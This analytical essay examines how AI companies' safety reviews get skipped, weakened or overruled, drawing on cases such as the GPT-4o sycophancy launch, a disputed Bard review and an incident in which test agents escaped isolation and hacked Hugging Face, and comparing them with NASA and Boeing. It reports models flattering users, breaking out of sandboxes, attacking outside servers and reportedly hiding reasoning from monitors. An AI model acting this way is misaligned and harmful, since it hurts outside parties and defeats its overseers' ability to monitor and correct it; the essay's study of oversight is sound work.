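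Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers to what extent Anthropic broke its promises by abandoning them. He also reports the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and argues that making specific commitments was a mistake. Karnofsky may be right that the old commitments were badly designed, but employees, customers and officials had several years to rely on them, and a promise to pause is useful mainly because it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change openly, so critics could see what had changed.

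Small changes to a written rule attract less attention than large ones. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's refusals, and that a few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. That may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company adjusted the standard to fit the threat or to fit the security it had.

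The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July, so anyone checking whether a release followed the rules first has to work out which version applied on the release date.

### Hearing the objection and launching anyway

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is the best-documented case, because the company described it in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The update made ChatGPT validate people's doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

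Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so they had only their impression to set against the good results. The company relied on those results and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

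These testers weren't a review body, and nothing in OpenAI's rules required anyone to follow their advice. The problem was also outside the scope of the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for flattery. So the decision broke no rule, and the SAG probably wouldn't have prevented it even if it had worked perfectly. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

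In April 2023, the *New York Times* reported an earlier kind of override at Google. Two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for these reviews, changed their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

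Gennai disputed this. She told the paper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that she passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited experimental launch with extra protections. Google did open Bard gradually and label it an experiment.

If the sources are right, this was worse than an open override. A chief executive who rejects a recommendation knows what it was, but leaders who receive a softened assessment may approve a launch without learning that anyone wanted to stop it, and the file will show no disagreement. However, a manager who edits a reviewer's draft may be correcting mistakes. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the leaders would settle most of the dispute, but neither is public.

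In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI postponed this "adult mode". The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company's own advisers on wellbeing had opposed it because they worried about emotional dependence and about children getting access.

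OpenAI kept working on the feature after hearing the objection but shelved it in March 2026. When it delayed the launch earlier that month, the company cited more urgent work and stood by the principle. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but they had no vote, and it's hard for an outsider to tell from the cancellation whether they influenced it. Bad publicity, technical trouble with checking ages, and a wish to concentrate on other products could each have been enough.

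### Letting software do the review

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to keep the company's product risk reviews but have software, instead of people, carry out as many as 90% of them. The reviews cover matters such as privacy, harm to young people and the spread of false or violent content.

Previously, a product team needed approval from human assessors before it could release a new feature. Under the plan, the team fills in a questionnaire, and the software usually returns a decision and a list of requirements immediately. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human reviewers look at a project if it raises new risks or the team wants their help.

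Meta said this would speed up decisions and free its experts for difficult cases. It also said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human judgement for "novel and complex issues". But NPR's documents suggested the company was considering automation in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The 2019 privacy settlement described earlier obliges Meta to review new products. An automated review may well satisfy a requirement like that. The software would probably keep tidier records than a busy committee, and it might also apply the same standard more consistently.

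The questionnaire is the weak point because the people who answer it want to launch and may not know enough about privacy or child safety to recognise a problem. Suppose a team adds a feature that suggests new contacts and has to state on the form whether it is "aimed at" children. The team truthfully answers no, and the software approves the feature, although a third of its users turn out to be fourteen. An experienced assessor might have asked who would actually use it.

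It isn't clear how far Meta carried out the plan, and its product reviews are separate from its assessments of what a frontier model could help someone do. OpenAI automates many of its tests but has the SAG interpret the scores. This looks safer, as long as the group has time to question the scores.

### When is a lighter review reasonable?

Companies can defend some of this well. They update models constantly, most updates are harmless, and a committee that reviewed every one in full would soon start approving them without reading the documents. Anthropic found a similar problem with its own tests. Its original policy required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements, which pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, which relaxed the rule but may have improved the reviews.

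OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is an example of a proportionate approach. GPT-5.1 was an update to GPT-5, so OpenAI published a short addendum that described the safeguards as largely unchanged. OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4.1. A few pages giving the test results and the reason for a lighter review would have taken very little work and answered most of the criticism.

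The defence is weaker when a company decides that an update is small before testing it, because the review is partly meant to find out how much the update affects safety. OpenAI thought its flattering version of GPT-4o was a fairly subtle change, and concluded afterwards that it should stop regarding any launch as small. A change that hardly affects a model's chemistry score can still alter how it talks to a lonely person.

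Delay also does harm. After agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security in its research systems and wrote that this "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays also affected safety research. Constantin reported that OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, told reporters in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Delaying a tool for finding security flaws by a month also leaves defenders without it for that month.

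But these costs don't justify every shortcut. Anthropic's argument about competition concerns long pauses, during which a careless rival could take the lead. It doesn't apply to giving GPT-4o's testers a second week. OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra on 3 September, so it could probably have postponed GPT-4o's launch party to allow more testing.

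### The conditions that recur

Several conditions keep appearing in these cases, including in the disputes over the joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft. The cases became public because somebody complained, leaked a document or noticed that one was missing. Outsiders don't know how often a company faced the same pressures and reviewed its model properly, so the cases can't show how much each condition raises the odds of a weak review.

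- A rival has just launched something or is about to. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.
- Leaders fix the launch date before the test results arrive. Any extra test then counts as a delay, and the person who asks for it has to justify the cost.
- The scope of the review depends on a vague word. "Frontier" had no definition in OpenAI's framework, and under Anthropic's version 3.0 a new public model needs a fresh discussion of risk only if the company judges it "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report.
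- The people who want the launch also supply the facts or control the wording. This was true of Meta's questionnaires, and of Altman's alleged statements to OpenAI's directors about which features the joint board had approved.
- The case for launching is a number and the case against it is a judgement. A tester who says that a model feels wrong will usually lose to a chart of satisfied users, unless the company has decided beforehand that such a warning can stop a release.
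- Earlier models passed. GPT-4o's testers expected it to pass as well, which made one week seem tolerable, and each uneventful launch makes the next short review easier to defend.

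## Does review cover models used only inside the company?

Review covers some internal use, but less reliably than it covers releases. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has applied to significant agents that only staff use. But it did not clearly apply to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still experimenting on it and never planned to release it.

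In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them, and some never to be released. If a company reviews a system only when it plans to release it, the review will come late for most of these systems and never happen for those that stay internal.

The months before a release are also when people know least about a model. No customer has complained about it, and few outsiders have tried to break it. Meanwhile, staff may use it with fewer safeguards than customers would get and let it work on the company's own code. Stix and colleagues worry most about a company unknowingly assigning its AI research to a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such a model helped write the tests for its successor, a fault could carry over to the next model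 before any review body had examined the first.

Internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group. This is a good argument for starting with a small group, but somebody still has to decide when to expand it.

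Companies have differed on whether outside safety tests come before or after broad internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company answered that its outside tests for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came before. Another answered "after", so its staff were already using the model widely when the outside testers finished.

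### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. While looking for the answers to the test, agents running on these models got out of their isolated test environments, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

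Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents from separate tests exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures are based on an investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

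Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

OpenAI already had monitors that scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

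OpenAI also ran these agents, which used its least understood model, with much weaker protections than it gave the public. It had turned some protections off on purpose to measure the most the models could do. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the monitoring was off because the company had underestimated the model. Any rule that reserves the strictest checks for models that staff believe to be dangerous fails when staff underestimate a model.

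OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its handling of early warnings had contributed. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May had also seen disallowed internet access. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the messages or didn't grasp their significance. They had the damage repaired, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company first understood the episode mainly as a security issue. Closing a hole can resolve a security issue, but it doesn't stop a model that looks for holes from looking for another.

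In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the directors' Safety and Security Committee after it finished its investigation. The SAG may have looked at the research model earlier, but nothing in that disclosure or the August post suggests it did.

### Had the model already reached Critical?

Within days, several critics thought the model had met the Critical standard for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said it looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. If the critics were right, OpenAI was required to halt development in July,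 before it had said anything about Astra, and could not resume until it had specified Critical safeguards.

Johnson conceded that this was open to dispute, because the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. But a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That description fits better, though it isn't obvious that Hugging Face counts as well defended. Hundreds of agents also pooled their work, so it is hard to know how much one agent could have done alone.

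OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. The company's August post on the incident doesn't give a rating either. In September OpenAI described Astra as its "first model to reach the Critical level", which implies it never gave the research model that label.

A Critical finding would have changed little for the research model itself, because by 28 July OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It would have mattered more for the models that came next, because OpenAI would have had to specify Critical safeguards for the first time, before Astra made the need for them urgent.

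A similar argument had arisen in February 2026, when critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex that its framework requires when a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it said this one had not shown. Johnson told Nolan that this defence couldn't work for agents that had kept going for days. Johnson is right about the autonomy, though OpenAI could still argue that a test is not large-scale use.

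### New checks before staff use a model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also expanded its monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

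An Astra model must pass alignment tests, which resemble a release review, before staff can use it widely. The GPT-6 Astra system card calls these tests "blocking", meaning a model that fails them does not move on. The model must also go through a period of restricted use. But the card's section on internal deployment doesn't explain who sets the pass mark or whether an executive can waive a failure.

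By November, OpenAI was describing three stages for its models: research, use by employees, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The review before employee use checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. After that review, employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems. EconoTimes reports that the SAG settles disagreements about disclosing incidents, but it isn't clear whether it also conducts these reviews.

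Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The model still got access, but OpenAI noticed and stopped, which is a clear improvement on July.

Google DeepMind already had a rule for internal use. The third version of its framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan announced in September 2025, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research and development. The rule addresses the danger of a model helping to build its successor. It might not cover a model whose only dangerous skill is hacking, or a small experiment.

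Anthropic's current policy addresses a similar danger, since the company still promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence is a bit hard to share, because Constantin reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic said were misconfigured. Misconfigured tests can harm the same outsiders as misaligned models, although the two problems are different.

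### A board for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues had proposed a more formal arrangement more than a year before the incident. They wanted companies to set up two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together these would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce both the company's safety framework and a separate policy on who may use which model. Judging by their names, the team would probably do the daily work and the board would supervise it.

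Enforcement would rely on technical monitoring and human review. The usage policy would give staff different levels of access depending on what they needed and, possibly, on a security clearance. If the two bodies controlled these permissions, they could deny a department access to a model without having to persuade a chief executive to cancel a launch, which could give them a practical advantage over a group like the SAG.

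The proposal also calls for testing models for scheming before internal use and writing a system card at that point instead of at release. Selected staff and government agencies would see the card. For comparison, Stix and colleagues looked at industries that handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, and found risk evaluations and limits on access inside the organisation.

OpenAI's 2026 changes resemble parts of what Stix and colleagues recommend, especially the tests before staff use and the period of restricted access. The overseeing board is harder to get right. The recommendations are addressed to companies, so unless a company gave the board some independence, its members would work for the executives who wanted to use the model. They would also face a new kind of pressure from colleagues, who would complain immediately if they lost a model that writes half their code. Customers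 don't react this way when a release is blocked, because they have never used the product.

### When does an experiment become a deployment?

Training produces many saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers try them out constantly. Suppose Tarn, the invented company from earlier, saves a checkpoint every night. On Tuesday an engineer uses Monday's copy to fix a bug. She recommends it to her team, and by Friday 200 people are using it with access to the company's code, even though nobody ever decided to deploy it.

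*AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment to cover any "access and/or usage" within the company, which leaves unclear whether testing a model counts. A broad reading includes almost every experiment, so a review body would have thousands to examine. Under a narrower reading that excludes tests, the model that attacked Hugging Face was never deployed.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI wrote that before August 2026 it had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered them the riskiest, but the July tests were neither. The new rule mostly avoids this problem by replacing the word "deployment" with criteria based on how capable the model is and whether it can use tools. Someone still has to estimate how capable a partly trained model is, and OpenAI got that estimate wrong in July.

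A review before staff use can also come too late. A review body needs evidence of what a model can do, and the July incident happened while OpenAI was collecting that kind of evidence, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The blocking evaluation probably would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI had not yet reached the point of deciding on wider use. Monitoring and better isolation might have prevented it. AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that risks now emerge during development.

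A workable rule would probably require checks when a model is given new permissions. A checkpoint that runs in isolation would need monitoring but no meeting. Someone would have to sign off separately on giving it internet access, the company's code or a few hundred users. This rule would have caught Tarn's engineer on Tuesday, though it would also cause some irritation.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

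The question became more pressing in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

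The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

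Withholding a model from release keeps criminals from misusing it, unless they steal it. It does much less to reduce the danger that the model itself will act against its developers' wishes. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

Outsiders also lose most of their chances to learn about a model when it isn't released, because no launch prompts a system card and researchers have no public version to test. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how companies use the models internally. The law may not fill this gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Europe's rules might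 not cover the research model OpenAI blamed for the breach.

Some people in Mills's article favour a compromise in which companies keep the strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then depend on a model they couldn't examine directly, and an internal review body might be the only group able to object before staff started using it.

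## What makes a review hard to skip or overrule?

If a company uses its strongest models only internally, its review body may be the only group able to object, so it matters how easily the company can bypass it. Several design choices make this harder, but each works against only some kinds of bypass. For example, requiring a recorded approval for every release stops a product manager from launching before the board meets, but not a chief executive who reads the board's objections and launches anyway.

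AI companies haven't used such rules for long enough to show which ones work, so the better evidence comes from two inquiries in aerospace. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts after insulating foam hit the left wing during launch. The *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines how Boeing employees certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf. NASA and Boeing both had safety reviewers and written procedures, and both had already tried to make the reviewers more independent.

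### Who decides that a review is needed?

A product team can most easily avoid a review when it decides whether its own model needs one. If the permission checks suggested for internal use also covered releases, someone outside the team would instead choose between a full review and a short one, and record why. The Tarn model that its makers numbered 3.1 instead of 4 would then go to the board under either number.

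NASA's managers could classify their own problems. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off during another shuttle launch. The managers had labelled earlier losses from the same spot "in-flight anomalies", but they gave this one a lower status. The next mission flew safely, and nobody discussed the problem at Columbia's readiness review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that this omission may not have broken any of NASA's procedures.

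The board recommended that an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme decide what counts as an anomaly and have sole power to waive technical requirements. A report by Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

With an outside trigger, reviewers still depend on the product team's description of what changed. The trigger also produces many cases, which gives the company a reason to raise the threshold for a full review. Changes to the trigger therefore need the same approval as a release.

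### A lock on the servers

An approval is most useful if it lists the exact model version, the permitted uses, the date, and the approvers. A written rule requiring approval depends on everybody following it, but software can enforce the rule by blocking unapproved models from running.

Google does this with ordinary code. Its internal system for running programs, Borg, launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Google Cloud, so a committee could hardly look at each one. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the checks. For most code, at least one engineer other than the author has to approve a change. An isolated system then builds the program and issues a signed certificate that records where the code came from. The certificate includes a cryptographic hash, a short value that no longer matches the program if anyone alters it.

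When someone tries to run the program on Borg, the software compares it with the policy for that service. If the program doesn't comply, Borg won't start it or give it the credentials it needs to reach other systems, even if the person is normally allowed to run that service. The software rechecks running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

Google built this mainly to stop a single employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, from getting at users' data. In a book on security, Google engineers point out that such controls also help when a well-meaning colleague builds from unreviewed code by mistake. Some safety reviews are probably skipped by mistake too.

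An AI company could adapt the method by having its review body sign an approval containing the hash of the model's weights, its settings and its permitted uses. The servers would load nothing else. Retraining changes the weights, so a team couldn't run version 3.1 on the approval for version 3. The approval would include the settings because a new tool or set of instructions can change what a model does without changing its weights.

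The lock works only on servers that have it. Microsoft was running GPT-4 for its own users in India, so a lock at OpenAI wouldn't have stopped the test. To stop it, Microsoft's servers would have had to check for the joint board's signature.

Research is harder to lock. Google lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data, and it uses other controls for machine-learning code that engineers change constantly. The model that attacked Hugging Face was in a research setting of roughly this kind. A lock could have denied it network credentials, but that does little to stop a program that has found another way out.

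Google's engineers may have to run unreviewed code during an outage, so they can set a flag that overrides the block. They have to give a reason, which the system logs with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" option for customers, which lets a program run in violation of the policy but marks it in the audit log. Google also allows some of its own services to opt out of the block for a good enough reason.

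The flag turns a skipped review into an override recorded with a name and a reason. This helps as long as somebody reads the alerts. If engineers use the flag every week and nobody asks why, it becomes the normal way to release things.

AI companies may need such an exception less often than they expect, because the urgent fix for a harmful model is usually to withdraw it or go back to the previous version, which already has a signature. A company could reserve the flag for changes that tighten a safeguard, which would rule out using it to match a rival's launch. It could also make each use expire after two days and report each one to the directors.

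### Time to object, and reasons for going ahead

GPT-4o's testers had a week. A guaranteed minimum review period would have given them longer, provided it began when the reviewers had complete reports. Otherwise a launch team can submit a draft and spend the review period finishing it.

Columbia's engineers shortened their briefing on the foam strike to 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission then heard about it as a three-minute item. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that these managers met five times in 16 days, although the rules called for daily meetings. A minimum review time that exists only on paper can be ignored too. A company with a server lock could program it to reject any approval signed before the minimum time has passed.

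Tarn's chief executive could still wait out the period and then ignore the advice. To make that harder, a company can require the executive to answer the reviewers' objections in writing, and require that the directors receive both documents before the launch. The chief executive keeps the final say but can't easily claim later that nobody objected. The reviewers need to send their objections to the directors themselves, because a manager in between might soften them, as Google's reviewers reportedly alleged in the dispute over Bard.

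An override form should also ask the executive for evidence that the model is safe enough to release. After the foam strike, engineers made three attempts to get pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers turned them down, and seemed more interested in who was asking than in why. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. A form that asks only whether the reviewers proved a danger could repeat this mistake.

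The pictures might have led to a rescue. NASA later concluded that sending another shuttle for the crew would have been difficult but feasible if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day.

### Pay, budgets and access to the directors

In the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents, NASA failed to make its safety staff independent of the programmes they checked. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission told the agency to create a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA opened an office at its headquarters that July, but its head didn't get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere were still funded by the programmes they checked. Government auditors criticised this in 1990. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same dependence, and found that the safety staff who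 attended meetings about the foam that struck Columbia during launch had been largely silent.

The board contrasted this with organisations that had better records. The director of the Navy's nuclear reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most people who might press for a different decision. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks Air Force launches and has no schedule or cost targets. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking probably explains some of that gap, but the rockets and the spending on preparation may also have differed.

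More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, inspect parts or do related work for the FAA, and they must act independently of the company when they do. Boeing had given them a separate management structure, and the FAA panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who goes on furlough (temporary unpaid leave). Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. Some employees who raised concerns said their managers began to treat them differently or changed their assignments.

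The panel held more than 250 interviews and studied seven surveys, but it didn't measure how often retaliation happened. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which might have made them more guarded. The findings are good evidence that fear of retaliation can survive a reorganisation, but weaker evidence of how widespread that fear was.

At an AI company, nobody with a launch target should decide a reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal. But a reviewer who owns a lot of company stock may gain from a successful launch even if no manager applies pressure. Reviewers also need a budget for computing power. Without it, they can't repeat a doubtful test and have to accept the launch team's result.

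An executive has a harder time hiding or misdescribing a review that goes directly to the directors. If Helen Toner had received the joint board's decisions herself, she wouldn't have had to ask for the paperwork on the three GPT-4 features. But direct reporting doesn't fix every problem lower in the company. Boeing's directors set up a permanent safety committee in 2019, and the head of a new product safety group reported to it directly. Five years later, the panel still found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture. It also calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award for executives.

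### Reporting a skipped review

Reviewers can't object to a release they don't know about, so someone has to tell them. Boeing's experience shows how a reporting channel can fail. The company opened a confidential portal called Speak Up in 2019. The FAA panel found that employees doubted its anonymity, weren't sure which of several systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers, who didn't consistently enter those reports in the safety system. Managers could also end up investigating complaints about their own part of the company, and employees didn't always learn the outcome of their reports.

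A better channel would send complaints to someone outside the launch team's chain of command, and managers would have to log any complaints they heard in person. Most people will probably complain inside the company first, whatever legal protection they have for going outside it.

They also need to know that a review was due. Google publishes data internally on which systems comply with its code checks. An AI company could do the same with approvals, so that an engineer starting to use a new model can look up whether anyone has reviewed it. Even a good channel wouldn't have helped the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May 2026 and didn't recognise a problem.

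### Checking the process afterwards

Internal audit is a unit that reports to the directors and checks whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. It doesn't decide whether a model is safe. An auditor at Tarn might pick ten releases, compare each approval date with the date customers first got the model, and interview the reviewers about what they had time to read. This could uncover a skipped review, or a habit of calling every release an update, that nobody had reported.

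*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Model audits examine, for example, whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound. Audits of the surrounding systems cover security, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits examine who can approve or override a release, whether problems reach the right people, and whether the company follows its safety framework. Governance audits are the most relevant to whether a review can be bypassed, and also the cheapest, since they rely mainly on documents and interviews.

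The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Insiders know how the company works and can see sensitive material without taking it off the premises. The specialists add expertise and make the findings more believable. An annual audit is the usual minimum for high-risk areas. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after a serious event, such as a deployment without the required safety sign-off.

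Internal audit can discourage future bypasses, but it's too slow to stop most bypasses already under way. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so one that started with OpenAI's first warning about Astra would have finished after the launch. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would review roughly three releases after the fact.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Outsiders may see a purely internal audit as "marking one's own homework". People who move from a safety team to the audit unit could end up checking controls they designed, so they need a cooling-off period. Frequent audits take time from the staff who do the safety work, and showing auditors the weights or the details of safeguards creates another way for secrets to leak.

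An audit can also miss a problem when the paperwork is excellent. The paper's example is Equifax, the American credit agency, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but hadn't fixed known security flaws before its 2017 breach. To avoid this, auditors need interviews, incident records and logs as well as policies. The paper includes a made-up sample finding in which a company deleted important logs before anyone could investigate an incident.

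The paper bases this argument on how banks and other firms use internal audit, and doesn't report a trial at an AI company. The Navy's submarine safety programme provides some support. A separate organisation within it checks compliance, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held the programme up as a model for NASA. Boeing is a cautionary example, because its annual audits of employees who work on the FAA's behalf involved the supervisors who controlled those employees' pay.

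### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA and the Navy had detailed technical requirements, so an independent authority could control them and refuse to waive them. AI reviewers have much less to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" leaves nearly everything to judgement. Giving a committee sole power over waivers doesn't help much if the requirements are too vague to tell what would count as a waiver.

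A shuttle also stayed on the ground until launch, whereas an AI model is tested and used internally before release and updated afterward. An approval process built around one big decision would miss much of what happens in those stages.

Boeing employees who certify aircraft use legal authority delegated by the FAA, while members of an AI company's review body normally act only for their employer. The FAA can also act on the panel's findings. It accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in a statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and said it was tracking their completion. If employees backed by a regulator were afraid of losing pay, AI reviewers without that backing have at least as much reason to be.

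Both inquiries also looked at organisations that were already in trouble. They help explain how reviews fail, but they can't show how many bad launches frightened or underfunded reviewers still stopped.

### Can a veto do harm?

A review with veto power can become a formality. NASA had a formal readiness process for shuttle launches, and it approved the flights that followed a foam incident in October 2002, including Columbia's. After foam struck Columbia, the manager who chaired the mission team looked up the reasons for flying after the October incident and called them "lousy" in an email. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this as an admission that the earlier approval had been a rubber stamp.

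Adding another signature may not help, because each person can assume that the others did the checking. In 2002, a government-backed task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to every shuttle launch. The board wanted an independent group with the power to stop a launch, but it didn't think the three-key proposal was a perfect solution. It also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and can cause failures of their own.

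In the Navy's reactor programme, if nobody presents a minority opinion, management has to do the critical examination itself. A similar practice might keep an AI review body's veto from becoming a formality. The body could appoint one member to argue against each release, though people learn to argue without conviction if they know the launch will go ahead.

Independence can also make people less candid. The FAA panel heard from Boeing employees who hesitated to discuss compliance with the people certifying their work, and some said that a heated discussion could look like interference. A reviewer who hears about a problem early can help fix it while it is still easy to fix. Written records may also make people less candid if engineers worry that a blunt sentence will turn up in court. A company could let reviewers advise a team informally during development and have different reviewers make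 the final decision, but a small company may not have enough qualified people for that.

The last worry is delay. OpenAI guards against it by letting its leaders act without the Safety Advisory Group, but a deadline for the review would be fairer to both sides. If the reviewers missed it, the question would go to the directors, and the model would not advance until they decided. They would have to meet at short notice, which is a lot to ask of part-time directors.

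## What can a company's own reports prove?

A company's own reports can usually show that some kind of review took place. They are much weaker evidence that the reviewers saw the worst results, or that anyone took their advice. A reader who wants to know whether a review did its job has five claims to check:

- A review took place.
- It came before the release.
- It covered the model that users actually got, with the same settings and safeguards.
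- The reviewers had the relevant evidence.
- The company followed their advice.
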